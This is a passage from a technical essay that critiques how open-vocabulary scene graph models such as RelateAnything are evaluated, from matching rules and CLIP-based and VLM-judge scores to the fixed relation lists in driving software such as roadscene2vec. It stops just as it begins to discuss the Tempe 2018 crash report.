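RelateAnything takes an image and a set of boxes, which can come from any detector or from a person. For each pair of boxes it processes, it scores every phrase in a bank of 19,103 phrases. Of these, 10,102 come from RA-4M, a dataset that Neau made by having a VLM write relations for 474,413 images. The other 9,001 come from the vocabularies of three existing datasets. A user can add a phrase such as "reaching under" to the bank without retraining the model, but someone has to supply the phrase.

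The model therefore chooses from a very large bank of phrases instead of writing free text. The bank contains all the benchmarks' predicates, so withholding the answer list in Neau's tests means the model isn't told which 50 or so of those phrases a benchmark uses.

The training labels are plentiful but not fully checked. Software rejected 11.3% of the VLM's proposals because they contradicted the positions of the boxes, for example when a proposal had two objects touching but their boxes did not touch. A label like (person, wearing, tent) still passes this check because the two boxes overlap. Neau acknowledges that nobody has read a sample of the labels to estimate how many are correct.

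Like OvSGTR, the model scores a phrase through its text vector, e, but it compares e with two vectors for the pair of boxes. One of these, g, mainly represents their layout, and the other, a, mainly represents their appearance:

s = τ[α cos(g, e) + (1 − α) cos(a, e)] + β.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constants τ and β are the same for all phrases, but the model computes the weight α from the phrase itself. It learned an α of 1.00 for "behind", 0.82 for "holding" and 0.01 for "riding", without labels marking which predicates are spatial.

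### Training when several phrases are true

Treating every unlabelled phrase as false during training does more harm with a bank of 19,103 phrases than with 50 predicates. If an annotator labels a man and a horse "riding", the phrases "sitting on" and "mounted on" are usually true as well.

Neau estimates P(q | p), the probability that phrase q is also true when the label is p. The estimates draw on 706,000 pairs of boxes that have more than one label. Training then gives each unlabelled phrase less weight the more likely it is to be true. With a single correct phrase p, the loss is

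L = −log [ exp s(p) / (exp s(p) + Σ (1 − P(q | p)) exp s(q)) ],

where the sum runs over the other phrases in the comparison.

Suppose a pair is labelled "riding", and exp s is 4 for "riding", 4 for "sitting on" and 1 for "under". Without the discount, the fraction is 4/9 and the loss is 0.81, so training strongly lowers the score of "sitting on". With the discount, if P("sitting on" | "riding") is 0.9, "sitting on" adds only 0.4 to the sum. The fraction rises to 4/5.4 and the loss falls to 0.30. Opposites get no discount, so "below" still counts in full when a pair is labelled "above".

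The full version of the loss also accepts synonyms of the label, weighted by how likely each is to mean the same thing. This makes the model less dependent on one annotator's wording, but it may blur real differences in meaning. Neau mentions one family of 538 phrases that includes "holding", "grasping" and "carrying", although a person can hold a suitcase without carrying it.

### Why "above" and "below" look alike

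Text encoders learn what words mean largely from the contexts they appear in, and opposites appear in nearly the same contexts. In the encoder that Neau started with, "above" and "below" have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and "to the left of" and "to the right of" have one of 0.99. Synonyms average 0.96, so the encoder hardly distinguishes synonyms from opposites.

This limits any model that scores relations by comparing them with these vectors. If u and v are the text vectors for two phrases, both of length 1, and z is the vector for a pair of objects, also of length 1, then

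|cos(z, u) − cos(z, v)| = |z · (u − v)| ≤ √(2 − 2 cos(u, v)).

The scores for "above" and "below" can differ by at most √0.1, or about 0.32. The gap is much smaller when z matches "above" exactly, which is the goal of training. "Above" then scores 1 and "below" scores 0.95, so a small error in z can reverse their order. Neau concludes that no visual model trained on such vectors can reliably tell the two apart. That is slightly too strong, because a gap of 0.05 is enough to rank them correctly if z is accurate.

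Neau's correction is a smaller text encoder that learns to imitate the original with some changes. For each known pair of opposites, training adds a penalty of the form

max(0, cos(u, v) − m),

which disappears once the cosine is below a chosen margin m. Another penalty keeps synonyms close together, and a third preserves each phrase's neighbourhood, so that the encoder doesn't separate opposites by discarding other distinctions.

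The last column of the table gives the probability that a random pair of synonyms has a higher cosine than a random pair of opposites.

| Text encoder | Mean cosine, synonyms | Mean cosine, opposites | Synonyms closer than opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Original with the average vector subtracted | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Corrected | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Subtracting the average vector, a common remedy for crowded text vectors, moves synonyms apart along with opposites. The corrected encoder distinguishes synonyms from opposites much better, but the share of phrases whose nearest neighbour is a synonym fell from 36% to 29%. The correction pushes apart only the opposites that Neau supplied. It isn't designed to separate "holding" from "swinging", which are not opposites.

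Better text vectors don't guarantee that the model recognises the relation in an image. On SpatialSense, the finished model's area under the curve was 0.60 for "above" and 0.64 for "to the left of", where guessing gives 0.5. But when Neau swapped subject and object on PSG, the model got the direction right 97% of the time. SpatialSense's adversarial relations probably explain part of the difference.

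### Matching words with the labels

When Neau withheld the list and accepted synonyms, mean recall at 50 rose from 28.2% to 34.5% on VG150 and from 29.5% to 34.6% on IndoorVG, but fell from 30.6% to 28.3% on PSG. The change in the scoring rule affects these comparisons, as it does those of ordinary recall. Ranking the annotator's exact phrase among all 19,103 phrases requires no synonym matching. Its median rank was 1 on VG150 and IndoorVG and 10 on PSG.

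Neau then scored the same outputs on PSG with different matchers. He compared RelateAnything with five models that write their relations as text: ROBIN-3B, a scene graph model built on a three-billion-parameter VLM, and four general VLMs. All six models received the annotated boxes but not PSG's predicates.

An exact matcher accepts an answer only if it is the same as the annotator's phrase. A nearest-word matcher converts each answer to the most similar predicate on PSG's list. A threshold matcher accepts an answer if its text vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the label's vector. "Pairs reached" is the share of annotated pairs for which the model gave any usable relation. All values are percentages.

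| Model | Matcher | R@50 | mR@50 | Pairs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelateAnything | exact | 13.6 | 13.0 | 99.7 |
| RelateAnything | threshold | 36.8 | 31.3 | 99.7 |
| ROBIN-3B | exact | 26.2 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| ROBIN-3B | nearest word | 35.7 | 22.9 | 77.4 |
| ROBIN-3B | threshold | 37.9 | 25.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | threshold | 15.6 | 5.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | threshold | 10.2 | 3.3 | 23.6 |
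| InternVL3.5-8B | threshold | 9.6 | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | threshold | 9.1 | 2.2 | 23.4 |

On mean recall, ROBIN leads by 7.0 points with exact matching, but RelateAnything leads by 6.2 points with the threshold, even though neither model's output changed. On ordinary recall, ROBIN leads with both matching rules. Neau could therefore have presented either model as better by choosing a matching rule and a measure, but he reports the whole range.

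Exact matching particularly penalizes a model that can choose among many near-synonyms. RelateAnything might answer "on the right of" where the label is "to the right of". Under exact matching, its R@50 was 40.1% when it was given PSG's 56 predicates and 13.6% when it was not. Accepting similar phrases raised the lower score to 36.8%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from wording, if the similarity threshold accepts only real synonyms.

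Neau examined RelateAnything's exact-match errors on PSG and found that it answered "beside" for 28% of the pairs labelled "in front of" and "in" for another 22%. For pairs labelled "carrying", it answered "wearing" 33% of the time. He describes such answers as neighbours of the label or as implied by it. Someone in front of a car can also be beside it, but being in front of a car is quite different from being in it. Neau also warns that tolerant matching rewards models for overusing "on" and "in", because these words belong to most groups of synonyms.

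The threshold needs care because a cosine of 0.60 can indicate different degrees of similarity in different text encoders. When Neau used a threshold set for one encoder with another, it accepted only 0.6% of true synonyms, and the model's score fell to zero. Scores also vary between suitable thresholds. RelateAnything's R@50 on PSG was 36.8% with the threshold shared by all models and 30.5% with one calibrated for Neau's own evaluation.

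The general VLMs did badly partly because they left out most of the annotated pairs. Qwen3-VL-32B named a relation for 35.5% of the pairs and recovered 15.6% of the labels, so it was right for roughly 44% of the pairs it described. The equivalent figure for ROBIN is about 58%. These are rough estimates, and they may be too high if the pairs a model describes tend to be the easier ones. The general VLMs also seem to have recovered few of the rarer predicates, since their mean recall was only 2 to 5%. All four are small for current VLMs, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

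### A language model as the matcher

*Synthetic Visual Genome 2*, which tests models on video, uses GPT-4o-mini to compare the model's word with the annotator's, without showing it the video. GPT-4o-mini classifies each pair as identical words, synonyms, a broader and a narrower term, words that partly overlap in meaning, or a mismatch. The lenient rule counts everything except a mismatch as correct, while the strict rule accepts only identical words.

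The choice between these rules can reverse a ranking. The table shows the percentage of objects that two models named correctly in the paper's own test set of 100 videos. TRASER is the model the paper introduces.

| Model | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| TRASER | 79.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65.5 | 33.4 |

TRASER leads by 13.5 points under the lenient rule and trails by 4.6 under the strict one. The paper claims that TRASER has the highest strict score for objects on every dataset, but its own results for this test set contradict that.

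The paper gives only lenient scores for relations. GPT-5 recovered 19.4% of the relations in the same videos and TRASER 18.7% when the predicted and annotated times had to overlap by at least half. When the required overlap was only a tenth, TRASER recovered 20.8% and GPT-5 20.5%. Without strict scores, readers can't tell how many of these answers were exact and how many were only broader terms.

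The origin of the labels may also have affected the results. GPT-5 drafted the relations in this test set, and human annotators then corrected them. GPT-5 also wrote the relation labels in TRASER's main training dataset. GPT-5 and TRASER may therefore share some of the test's wording, which would help them most under a strict scoring rule.

To check the matcher, the researchers compared its decisions with those of people for 150 pairs of relation words. They report Cohen's kappa, which is

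κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 when only identical words and synonyms counted as correct and 0.79 under the lenient rule. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini applies the categories much as people do. It doesn't show that a broader term should count as correct, because the people were applying the same categories.

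Training can also use exact matching, as it did for HOID-R1. *SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) puts PSG's complete word lists in the prompt and rewards a relation only if all three labels match the annotation exactly and the boxes overlap enough. It also penalises the share of a model's relations that match no annotation, calling these relations hallucinations. If a model writes five relations and three match, that share is 2/5, even if the other two are true but unlabelled. The penalty therefore discourages some correct answers as well as invented ones.

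### Comparing words with the image

Since a word matcher can't check whether an answer is true of the image, another approach is to leave out the labels and measure how well the answer fits the image. Neau, Falomir and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Image-Relation Alignment*, do this with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors that can be compared directly. They crop the image to the smallest box that contains both objects and compare the crop's vector c with the vector t for the triplet's text:

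score(c, t) = max(cos(c, t), 0).

The average over an image's k relations would reward a model for giving only its safest answer. To discourage this, the RelCLIPScore divides the average by a term that should shrink as the model describes more pairs:

RelCLIPScore = average score / (log(p − k) + 0.00001), with p = m(m − 1)/2,

where m is the number of objects and p the number of possible pairs when direction is ignored.

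The formula fails when a model describes nearly every pair. With five objects, p is 10. If the average score stays at 0.24 and the logarithm is natural, the formula gives the following results.

| Relations predicted | Denominator | RelCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.00001 | 24,000 |
| 10 | undefined | undefined |

At nine relations, the logarithm is zero and only the tiny constant remains, so the score rises about 70,000-fold. At ten, the score is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. The same happens for an image with two objects as soon as a model describes their only possible pair.

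The published results probably don't depend on this term. The tables give scores of about 24, which matches average cosines of 0.24 multiplied by 100. In the main comparison, the models also received the pairs they had to describe, so they couldn't improve their scores by choosing how many pairs to describe. The same paper's second formula, for cases where labels are available, is presumably misprinted. As printed, it divides twice a product by the same product, so it always equals 2, but the reported values vary.

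Whether the score ranks the right predicate first is a more serious question. Neau and colleagues took each annotated relation, replaced its predicate in turn with every other predicate that annotators had used for the same two object names, and checked where the original ranked. The best scorer was NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to detect changes in wording that alter the meaning. It ranked the annotator's predicate first for 30.2% of relations on PSG and 22.8% on Visual Genome.

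Because several predicates can be true at once, the paper also reports a rank score, θ = 1 − rank/L, where L is the number of candidates. NegCLIP scored 66% on PSG and 65% on Visual Genome. If the top rank counts as zero, as the notation suggests, a random order would average 1/2 + 1/(2L), which is 55% for ten candidates and 62.5% for four. The paper doesn't give the list lengths, so it is unclear how far above chance these results are.

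One of CLIP's most common confusions on PSG was scoring "swinging" above the annotated predicate "holding" for a person and a baseball bat. Neau and colleagues consider most such confusions to be ambiguous cases in which both predicates are true. That is plausible if the person was in the middle of a swing, but if the person was only waiting with the bat, CLIP gave the higher score to a false predicate.

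Scores based on text vectors can also miss errors of direction. The crop for (child, reaching under, van) is the same as the crop for (van, reaching under, child), so only the text vectors can distinguish the two. The score can therefore penalise a reversed relation only if the text encoder is sensitive to word order.

### Distant and unequal-sized pairs

A crop can also contain a lot besides the relation. In one photograph of a large cow and a much smaller one, CLIP scored "cow eating cow" at 0.38 and the more realistic "cow over cow" at 0.16. Neau and colleagues suggest that CLIP responded to what the large cow was doing and not to the smaller one. For a person standing some distance in front of a wall, CLIP gave its highest scores to "holding", "touching" and "jumping over".

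A test of the same difficulty in VLMs compared 1,000 PSG pairs in which one box was more than five times the size of the other with 1,000 more evenly sized pairs. It also compared 1,000 pairs separated by at least 20% of the image size with 1,000 pairs whose boxes overlapped. The two objects in each pair were marked in different colours, and each VLM had to name their relation. "Agreement" is the percentage of answers that matched the annotator's predicate.

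| Model | Pairs | NegCLIP score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | similar size | 24.15 | 40.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | unequal size | 23.91 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | overlapping | 23.78 | 36.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | distant | 23.01 | 30.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | similar size | 24.11 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | unequal size | 23.89 | 10.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | overlapping | 24.01 | 11.7 |
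| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | distant | 22.98 | 3.7 |

Agreement fell by 17% to 68% of its original value, while the NegCLIP image-text score fell by 1% to 4%. Some of the drop in agreement may come from differences in wording, since the VLMs could use other phrases. But if much of it comes from real errors, the NegCLIP score barely reflects them. A child beside a van is an unequal-sized pair, and a pedestrian some way ahead of a car is a distant pair.

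Comparing whole models has the same problem. On PSG, LLaVA-OneVision had the highest average NegCLIP score of five VLMs, at 24.02, and InternVL3 scored 23.94. Yet InternVL3's answers matched the annotators' 31.0% of the time, almost twice as often as LLaVA-OneVision's, at 16.1%. Neau and colleagues take this wide spread in agreement as a sign that exact agreement is a poor measure for open vocabularies. It could equally mean that the image-text score is too coarse to separate the models, since even the annotators' relations averaged only 24.47.

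### A vision-language model as the judge

A VLM can also judge from the image whether a stated relation is true, which allows credit for true relations that nobody labelled. Neau used this method to compare RelateAnything with OvSGTR on 199 PSG images. Both models received boxes from the same detector and chose from PSG's 56 predicates. Neau showed the judge one relation at a time, with the two boxes drawn on the image. The judge came from a different model family from the VLM that labelled RelateAnything's training data.

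Counting accepted relations would favour a model that outputs "on" wherever possible, because "on" is often true but rarely informative. Having the judge rate how informative each relation was, from 0 to 3, didn't solve this, because OvSGTR's "on" relations averaged higher (1.05) than its other relations (0.72).

Neau instead weighted each accepted relation by how rare its predicate is in PSG's training labels:

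I = Σ −log₂ p(r), summed over the accepted relations r,

where p(r) is the predicate's share of those labels. "On" makes up about 20% of them, so it is worth −log₂ 0.20, or 2.3 bits. "Riding" makes up about 0.76% and is worth 7.0 bits. The table shows averages per image when each model contributes its ten highest-scoring pairs.

| Model | Relations output | Accepted | Bits per accepted relation | Total bits |
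|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelateAnything | 9.8 | 4.07 | 4.57 | 18.6 |
| OvSGTR | 9.8 | 4.33 | 3.09 | 13.4 |

The judge accepted slightly more of OvSGTR's relations, but each scored about a third fewer bits, so RelateAnything scored 39% higher overall. For comparison, the annotators' relations for these images scored 27.9 bits per image.

Repetition can raise this score, although Neau writes that it can't. A model that output 9.8 true "on" relations per image would earn 22.6 bits, more than either model in the table. Few photographs contain that many, so the problem may be small in practice.

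A greater limitation is that the weights come from the benchmark's own list. A phrase such as "reaching under" never appears among PSG's labels, so the formula would give it infinite value. The judge could assess such a phrase, but this version of the score can't include it. Neau reports that another way of estimating information without reference labels ranks the two models in the same order.

Neau tested how often the judge accepted false relations by replacing some predicates with others from the same image. The judge accepted 27.5% of all 556 replacements and 20.1% of the 369 that he classes as specific. He treats 20.1% as an upper limit on the judge's error rate for specific predicates, since some replacements are true by chance. But if the judge accepted every true relation and 20.1% of false ones, RelateAnything's acceptance rate of 42% would mean that only about 27% of its relations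 were true, and the figure for OvSGTR would be about 30%.

False acceptances matter more for rare predicates because each one adds more to the score. A predicate that accounts for about one label in 2,900 is worth 11.5 bits. If the judge accepts 20.1% of false relations, a false relation with that predicate scores as much on average as a true "on" that the judge always accepts.

Neau also showed the judge two complete graphs and asked which was better. When each model output as many relations as it normally would, the judge preferred OvSGTR's graph in 49 of 58 clear decisions. RelateAnything's graphs were longer, averaging 18.3 relations to OvSGTR's 10.3. When both models contributed their ten best pairs, the judge preferred RelateAnything's graph in 40 of 64. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the second result is much weaker than the first.

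The change could mean that RelateAnything's additional relations were often false, or that the judge favors short graphs. Neau notes that the comparison can't separate these explanations, and he uses the information score as his main result because it assesses relations individually. His own model also has its clearest lead on that score. He acknowledges that OvSGTR's output contains fewer false claims and advises users who can't tolerate a false relation to choose a shorter graph.

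### "Holding" and "swinging"

If a person is swinging a baseball bat and the model outputs "holding", the answer is true but incomplete, but if the person is only holding the bat and the model outputs "swinging", the answer is false. The table applies each scoring method to both cases. No experiment has compared all the methods on this pair, so the entries are derived from the rules and results above.

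| Scoring method | Swinging, model outputs "holding" | Holding, model outputs "swinging" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Text similarity with a threshold | depends on the threshold | same verdict |
| Lenient language-model matcher | probably correct | probably correct |
| Image-text similarity | may score nearly as well as "swinging" | may score higher than "holding" |
| VLM judge | correct | wrong, if the judge notices |
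| VLM judge with information weights | correct, usually for fewer bits | no bits, if the judge notices |

Exact matching marks both answers wrong, even though one is true. Text similarity can't separate the two cases, because the cosine similarity between "holding" and "swinging" is the same whichever word is the label. The lenient matcher can't separate them either, since it accepts a narrower term as readily as a broader one, and so would give credit for "swinging" even when no swing happened.

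Of these methods, only a judge that sees the photograph could treat the cases differently for the right reason, but whether it does so reliably is unknown. Neau's replacement predicates came from elsewhere in the same image, so many were probably easy to reject. A stricter control would replace "holding" with "swinging" in photographs where people had checked that nobody was swinging anything, much as Haystack does with its explicit negatives.

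Even an accurate judge assesses only what the model outputs. For the child and the van, it would accept "near" and not penalize the model for omitting "reaching under". A lenient matcher might also accept "near" as a broader term for an annotator's "reaching under".

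## Relation lists in driving software

Software that describes traffic scenes often computes relations instead of learning them from people's phrases. It estimates where each object is and applies a rule, such as "closer than 16 feet". This avoids many of the problems with synonyms and missing labels, but the software can express only relations that somebody has written a rule for.

The open-source tool *roadscene2vec* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) converts video from a forward-facing camera into one scene graph per frame. Its seven default object types match those of the driving simulator CARLA: car, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, lane, light and sign.

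An object detector first draws a box around each object. The tool then projects the image onto a flat view of the road from above and estimates each object's position relative to the ego vehicle, the car that carries the camera. Finally, it compares distances and angles with thresholds to assign 14 relations.

| Kind | Relations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Near_Collision, Super_Near, Very_Near, Near, Visible | within 4, 7, 10, 16 or 25 feet |
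| Direction | eight sectors, such as Front_Left and Rear_Right | angle between two vehicles, if they are within the "Near" distance |
| Lane | isIn | sideways distance from the ego vehicle, compared with half a lane's width |

Suppose another car is 12 feet ahead of the ego vehicle and 5 feet to the right, on a road with 12-foot lanes. The distance is √(12² + 5²) = 13 feet, so the car is "Near". If the eight sectors are equal, it is also "Front_Right". Because 5 feet is less than half a lane, the tool places it in the middle lane.

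A graph of this kind could record the child reaching under the van as little more than a pedestrian very close to a car. It would omit the ball, which fits none of the seven types. Users can change all the lists and thresholds, but a new relation needs a rule that can compute it, and the positions of two boxes on a map don't show whether a child is reaching under a van or just crouching beside it.

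### Searching recorded drives

Companies that develop automated vehicles record far more video than people can watch and need to know which situations it contains. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, use scene graphs to search such recordings. They chose roadscene2vec because they knew of no other open-source tool that builds explicit scene graphs of driving scenes from camera data.

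Their method has three steps:

1. The tool converts every frame into a scene graph. The researchers added object tracking, so that a car keeps the same label from one frame to the next.
2. A person writes the scenario as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.
3. A program called a model checker finds the stretches of video that satisfy the formula.

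One of their scenarios is a vehicle that cuts in from the right. It has three stages: φ₁, the other vehicle drives in the lane to the right; φ₂, it moves partly into the ego vehicle's lane; and φ₃, it is directly ahead and closer than a chosen distance. The formula is

φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ F ¬φ₃)))).

"U" means "until" and "F" means "at some later point", so the first stage must last until the second begins, the second must last until the third begins, and the third must eventually end.

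The researchers tested the method on 850 real 15-second recordings from the Argoverse 2 dataset. They first used graphs from the camera alone, then added the dataset's annotated positions and speeds, and finally its detailed road maps. The table gives F1 scores. A match counted only if it identified the right vehicle and covered at least half of the scenario's duration.

| Scenario | Instances | Camera only | With motion data | With motion data and map |
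|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from the right | 64 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Following within 30 m | 1,370 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Following within 60 m | 1,948 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

All three scenarios use relations on the list, yet the camera-only scores are low. The tool assumes a three-lane road with the ego vehicle always in the middle lane, and its position estimates become unreliable when the car pitches on an uneven road. Tracking also causes errors because the software split each vehicle into about 1.6 tracks on average. When the researchers ignored which vehicle the method had picked, the last score in the table rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

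The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look. Argoverse 2 has no scenario labels, so Ramdhan and colleagues built a reference by applying rules to the dataset's annotations and maps, which the improved graphs also use. They acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with a simple rule-based method, although they checked some reference scenarios by hand.

### Unsecured cargo on a truck

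Ramdhan and colleagues note that roadscene2vec's list covers only standard elements of standard driving scenarios. One of their examples of something beyond it is unsecured cargo on a moving truck. To represent this, a graph would need an object type for cargo and a relation such as (cargo, isSecuredTo, truck). They did not test this example, but a query in the style of their other scenarios could be

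φ = isLoadOf(c, t) ∧ isMoving(t) ∧ ¬isSecuredTo(c, t),

where c is the cargo and t is the truck. The result depends on what the list contains. The next table assumes that the list has trucks and "isLoadOf", and that the model checker treats a relation missing from the graph as false.

| "Cargo" in the object list | "isSecuredTo" in the relation list | What the query finds |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | loose loads, plus secured loads whose fastenings the software missed |
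| yes | no | every load on a moving truck |
| no | yes | nothing |
| no | no | nothing |

The second row repeats the error of counting every unlabelled relation as false. A strict program would reject the query in the last row because it contains unknown words. A more permissive one would return zero results, as it would for recordings in which every load was secure. roadscene2vec's default lists have no type for trucks, so the search would fail even earlier with them.

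A developer could instead search for an effect of the loose load, such as hard braking. Ramdhan and colleagues found 65 cases in which a vehicle was following another that braked harder than 3 m/s². These might include a driver braking for falling cargo, but someone would have to watch all 65 to check, and the search would miss a load that shifted without making anyone brake.

Adding object types solves only part of the problem. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find work-zone objects, but the only relations they used were three directions, five distances and lane membership. Their graphs can represent a traffic cone near the car, but not a row of cones that closes a lane. They used the graphs to look for patterns in the failures of six models, which planned poor paths in 70% to 82% of the work-zone scenarios. They also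 used image features and human checks, so they may have noticed some patterns that the relations alone would miss.

The list also limits what developers can count. Ramdhan and colleagues counted cut-ins by weather and found 34 in sunshine, 20 under cloud and none in rain or snow. The zero for snow shows developers which recordings to collect next. Loose cargo has no row in such a table, so the table can't show whether recordings of it are missing. If a developer lists 20 scenarios and finds recordings of 18, coverage is 90% however many dangerous situations the list omits, including any like those in the 2018 Tempe and 2023 San Francisco crashes.

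### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list has advantages when every relation on it is exactly defined. In *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026) define 83 predicates by rules over measurable quantities such as position, speed and lane. They fixed the rules before evaluation and applied them unchanged to two driving datasets, nuPlan and nuScenes.

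Some thresholds come directly from traffic regulation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum following distance of

d_min = v × t(v),

where v is the speed and t(v) is a time gap that grows with speed. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the required gap is 1.5 seconds, so the minimum distance is 20.8 metres. A car that follows at 15 metres is too close, and anyone with the same measurements can check that result. Nobody could check a free-text answer such as "driving rather close" in the same way.

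Rules also give explicit negatives. The software can test every relevant pair of objects, so if it doesn't label a pair "follows", the pair doesn't meet the rule, provided that the measurements are correct. In VG150, a missing label may only mean that an annotator didn't mention the relation.

To test whether the rules match what people mean by the words, Chouai and colleagues had reviewers label cases from 200 scenarios in each dataset, including cases where the rules had not assigned the relation. Average F1 was 0.94 on nuPlan and 0.93 on nuScenes. "Overtakes" differed most between the datasets, scoring 0.93 on nuPlan and 0.87 on nuScenes. This is good evidence that the rules keep their meaning from one dataset to another, but the comparison covers only eight of the 83 predicates, and the rules used annotated positions and maps. A car would have to estimate these from its sensors, and the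 camera-only searches did this badly.

A fixed list doesn't give words a standard meaning by itself. Four of these studies use "near" for quite different distances:

| Study | Distance called "near" |
|---|---|
| Malawade and colleagues | up to 16 feet (4.9 m) |
| Liao and colleagues | 10 to 16 m |
| Ramdhan and colleagues | 18 to 30 m |
| Chouai and colleagues | a gap of 2 to 5 m between the objects' outlines |

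A car 12 metres ahead is "near" only in the second of these definitions. With roadscene2vec's default settings, it isn't even "Visible", because that relation ends at 25 feet (7.6 metres). The thresholds are published, though, so a reader can find the disagreement and correct for it.

Chouai and colleagues also tested whether their predicates help a VLM answer multiple-choice questions about traffic. They wrote out the relations in each scene and gave them to the model with or without the images. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

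| Question type | Images only | Images and predicates | Predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 53.2 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Assessing the situation | 76.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 |
| Recommending an action | 82.9 | 89.0 | 76.8 |
| Weather and lighting | 89.4 | 88.8 | 25.6 |

The predicates helped with questions they covered, though the gains would probably be smaller with relations computed from camera images. The list has no predicates for weather, so without the images the model could only guess about it. In one nuPlan scenario, the rules produced about 18,000 statements per frame, but none could describe rain, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

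### When fewer relations work better

Software that plans a car's path may not need many relations. In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) added scene graphs to the training prompts of driving models that take instructions in language. The graphs' relations fall into six groups: distance, front and back, side, location, road connections and traffic control. Each relation can join only certain types of object (a traffic light can control a lane but not a pedestrian), so software can reject malformed triplets automatically.

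They then tested the models in the CARLA simulator without the graphs. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each traffic violation. These are the results for one model, LMDrive:

| What the training prompts contained | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No scene graph | 41.5 |
| An empty scene graph | 44.1 |
| Road users without relations | 46.0 |
| Road users and the relations between them | 51.8 |
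| A graph with roads but no separate lanes | 46.2 |
| The full graph | 43.6 |

Relations between road users added 5.8 points to the score, while the fuller graphs did worse. Longer prompts may have hurt, since the full graph takes about six times as many tokens as the smallest one. The benefit also varies by model. SimLingo, which started at 87.4 on a different benchmark, gained at most 1.5 points. The experiment supports a short list for these simulated routes, but a simulator in which no truck ever loses a load can't test whether a model understands loose cargo.

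Malawade and colleagues found that distances, directions and lanes can be enough for a narrow task. They trained a model on scene graphs from simulated lane changes and had it classify real ones as safe or risky. It was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a model that used the images directly. However, about 17% of the real lane changes were risky, so calling every one safe would have been right about 83% of the time.

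If a system's task is to keep a legal distance from the vehicle ahead, a closed test of distance, speed and lane is the right test. Adding "reaching under" to the list would make the test longer but no more relevant. Even for the child beside the van, distance and motion might be enough to make a car slow down, but they would be less useful for predicting that the ball could roll into the road and the child could follow it.

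### Lists based on hazards

Relation labels can also describe how an object could endanger the car. *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2026) labels each relevant object with one of eight mechanisms, such as "rear_end", "sideswipe" or "head_on", one of three sides and one of four severity levels, which allows 96 combinations. Its model also uses information from US investigations of 3,331 crashes.

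On street images from the Cityscapes dataset, the model's R@50 was 62.8%, compared with 29.7% for *Neural Motifs*. Its mean recall was 76.1%, compared with 9.4%. The model was therefore much better at the less common hazard relations, although the researchers had only 820 labelled images for training and testing combined.

The contribution of the crash records is harder to judge. Without them, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 42.0% for severity and from 82.4% to 51.3% for the side of the hazard, even though the part of the model that predicts the side doesn't receive the crash information. Joint training may explain some of the drop in side accuracy, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the two versions also differed in other ways.

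The list of mechanisms is closed as well. For a truck with a loose load, the model could output "rear_end", "front" and "caution". This would draw attention to the truck but misidentify the danger, because none of the eight mechanisms describes an object falling from a vehicle.

### A question from outside the list

These studies come closest to testing an open-ended method in a search for school buses with their stop signs extended. Roadscene2vec has no relation or attribute for this, so Ramdhan and colleagues asked a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about the sign in each frame and stored the answers in the scene graphs. None of the Argoverse 2 recordings showed a bus stopped with its sign out, so they added seven dashcam videos that did.

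The method flagged all seven videos, but it also flagged seven of the other 850 recordings, so half of its alarms were false. F1 was 0.40 under the stricter rule, which required the right bus and at least half of the right time span. The VLM sometimes mistook a visible but folded sign for an extended one.

Seven videos are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a sign. The researchers also told the VLM what to look for, so the result doesn't show that it would have detected the sign without that prompt. A stronger test for rare road relations would mix videos of secured and unsecured loads and ask the model to describe anything unusual, without mentioning cargo.

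## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: two crashes involving situations the software did not represent

Nobody tells driving software in advance which relation will matter on a public road. Automated cars hit pedestrians in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, and in both crashes the software misdescribed the situation. The recorded data help show whether the software had no category for what happened or had the right category but applied a different one.

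The evidence from Tempe is stronger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report relied on data from Uber, and staff from Uber and Volvo were members of the group that documented the software.

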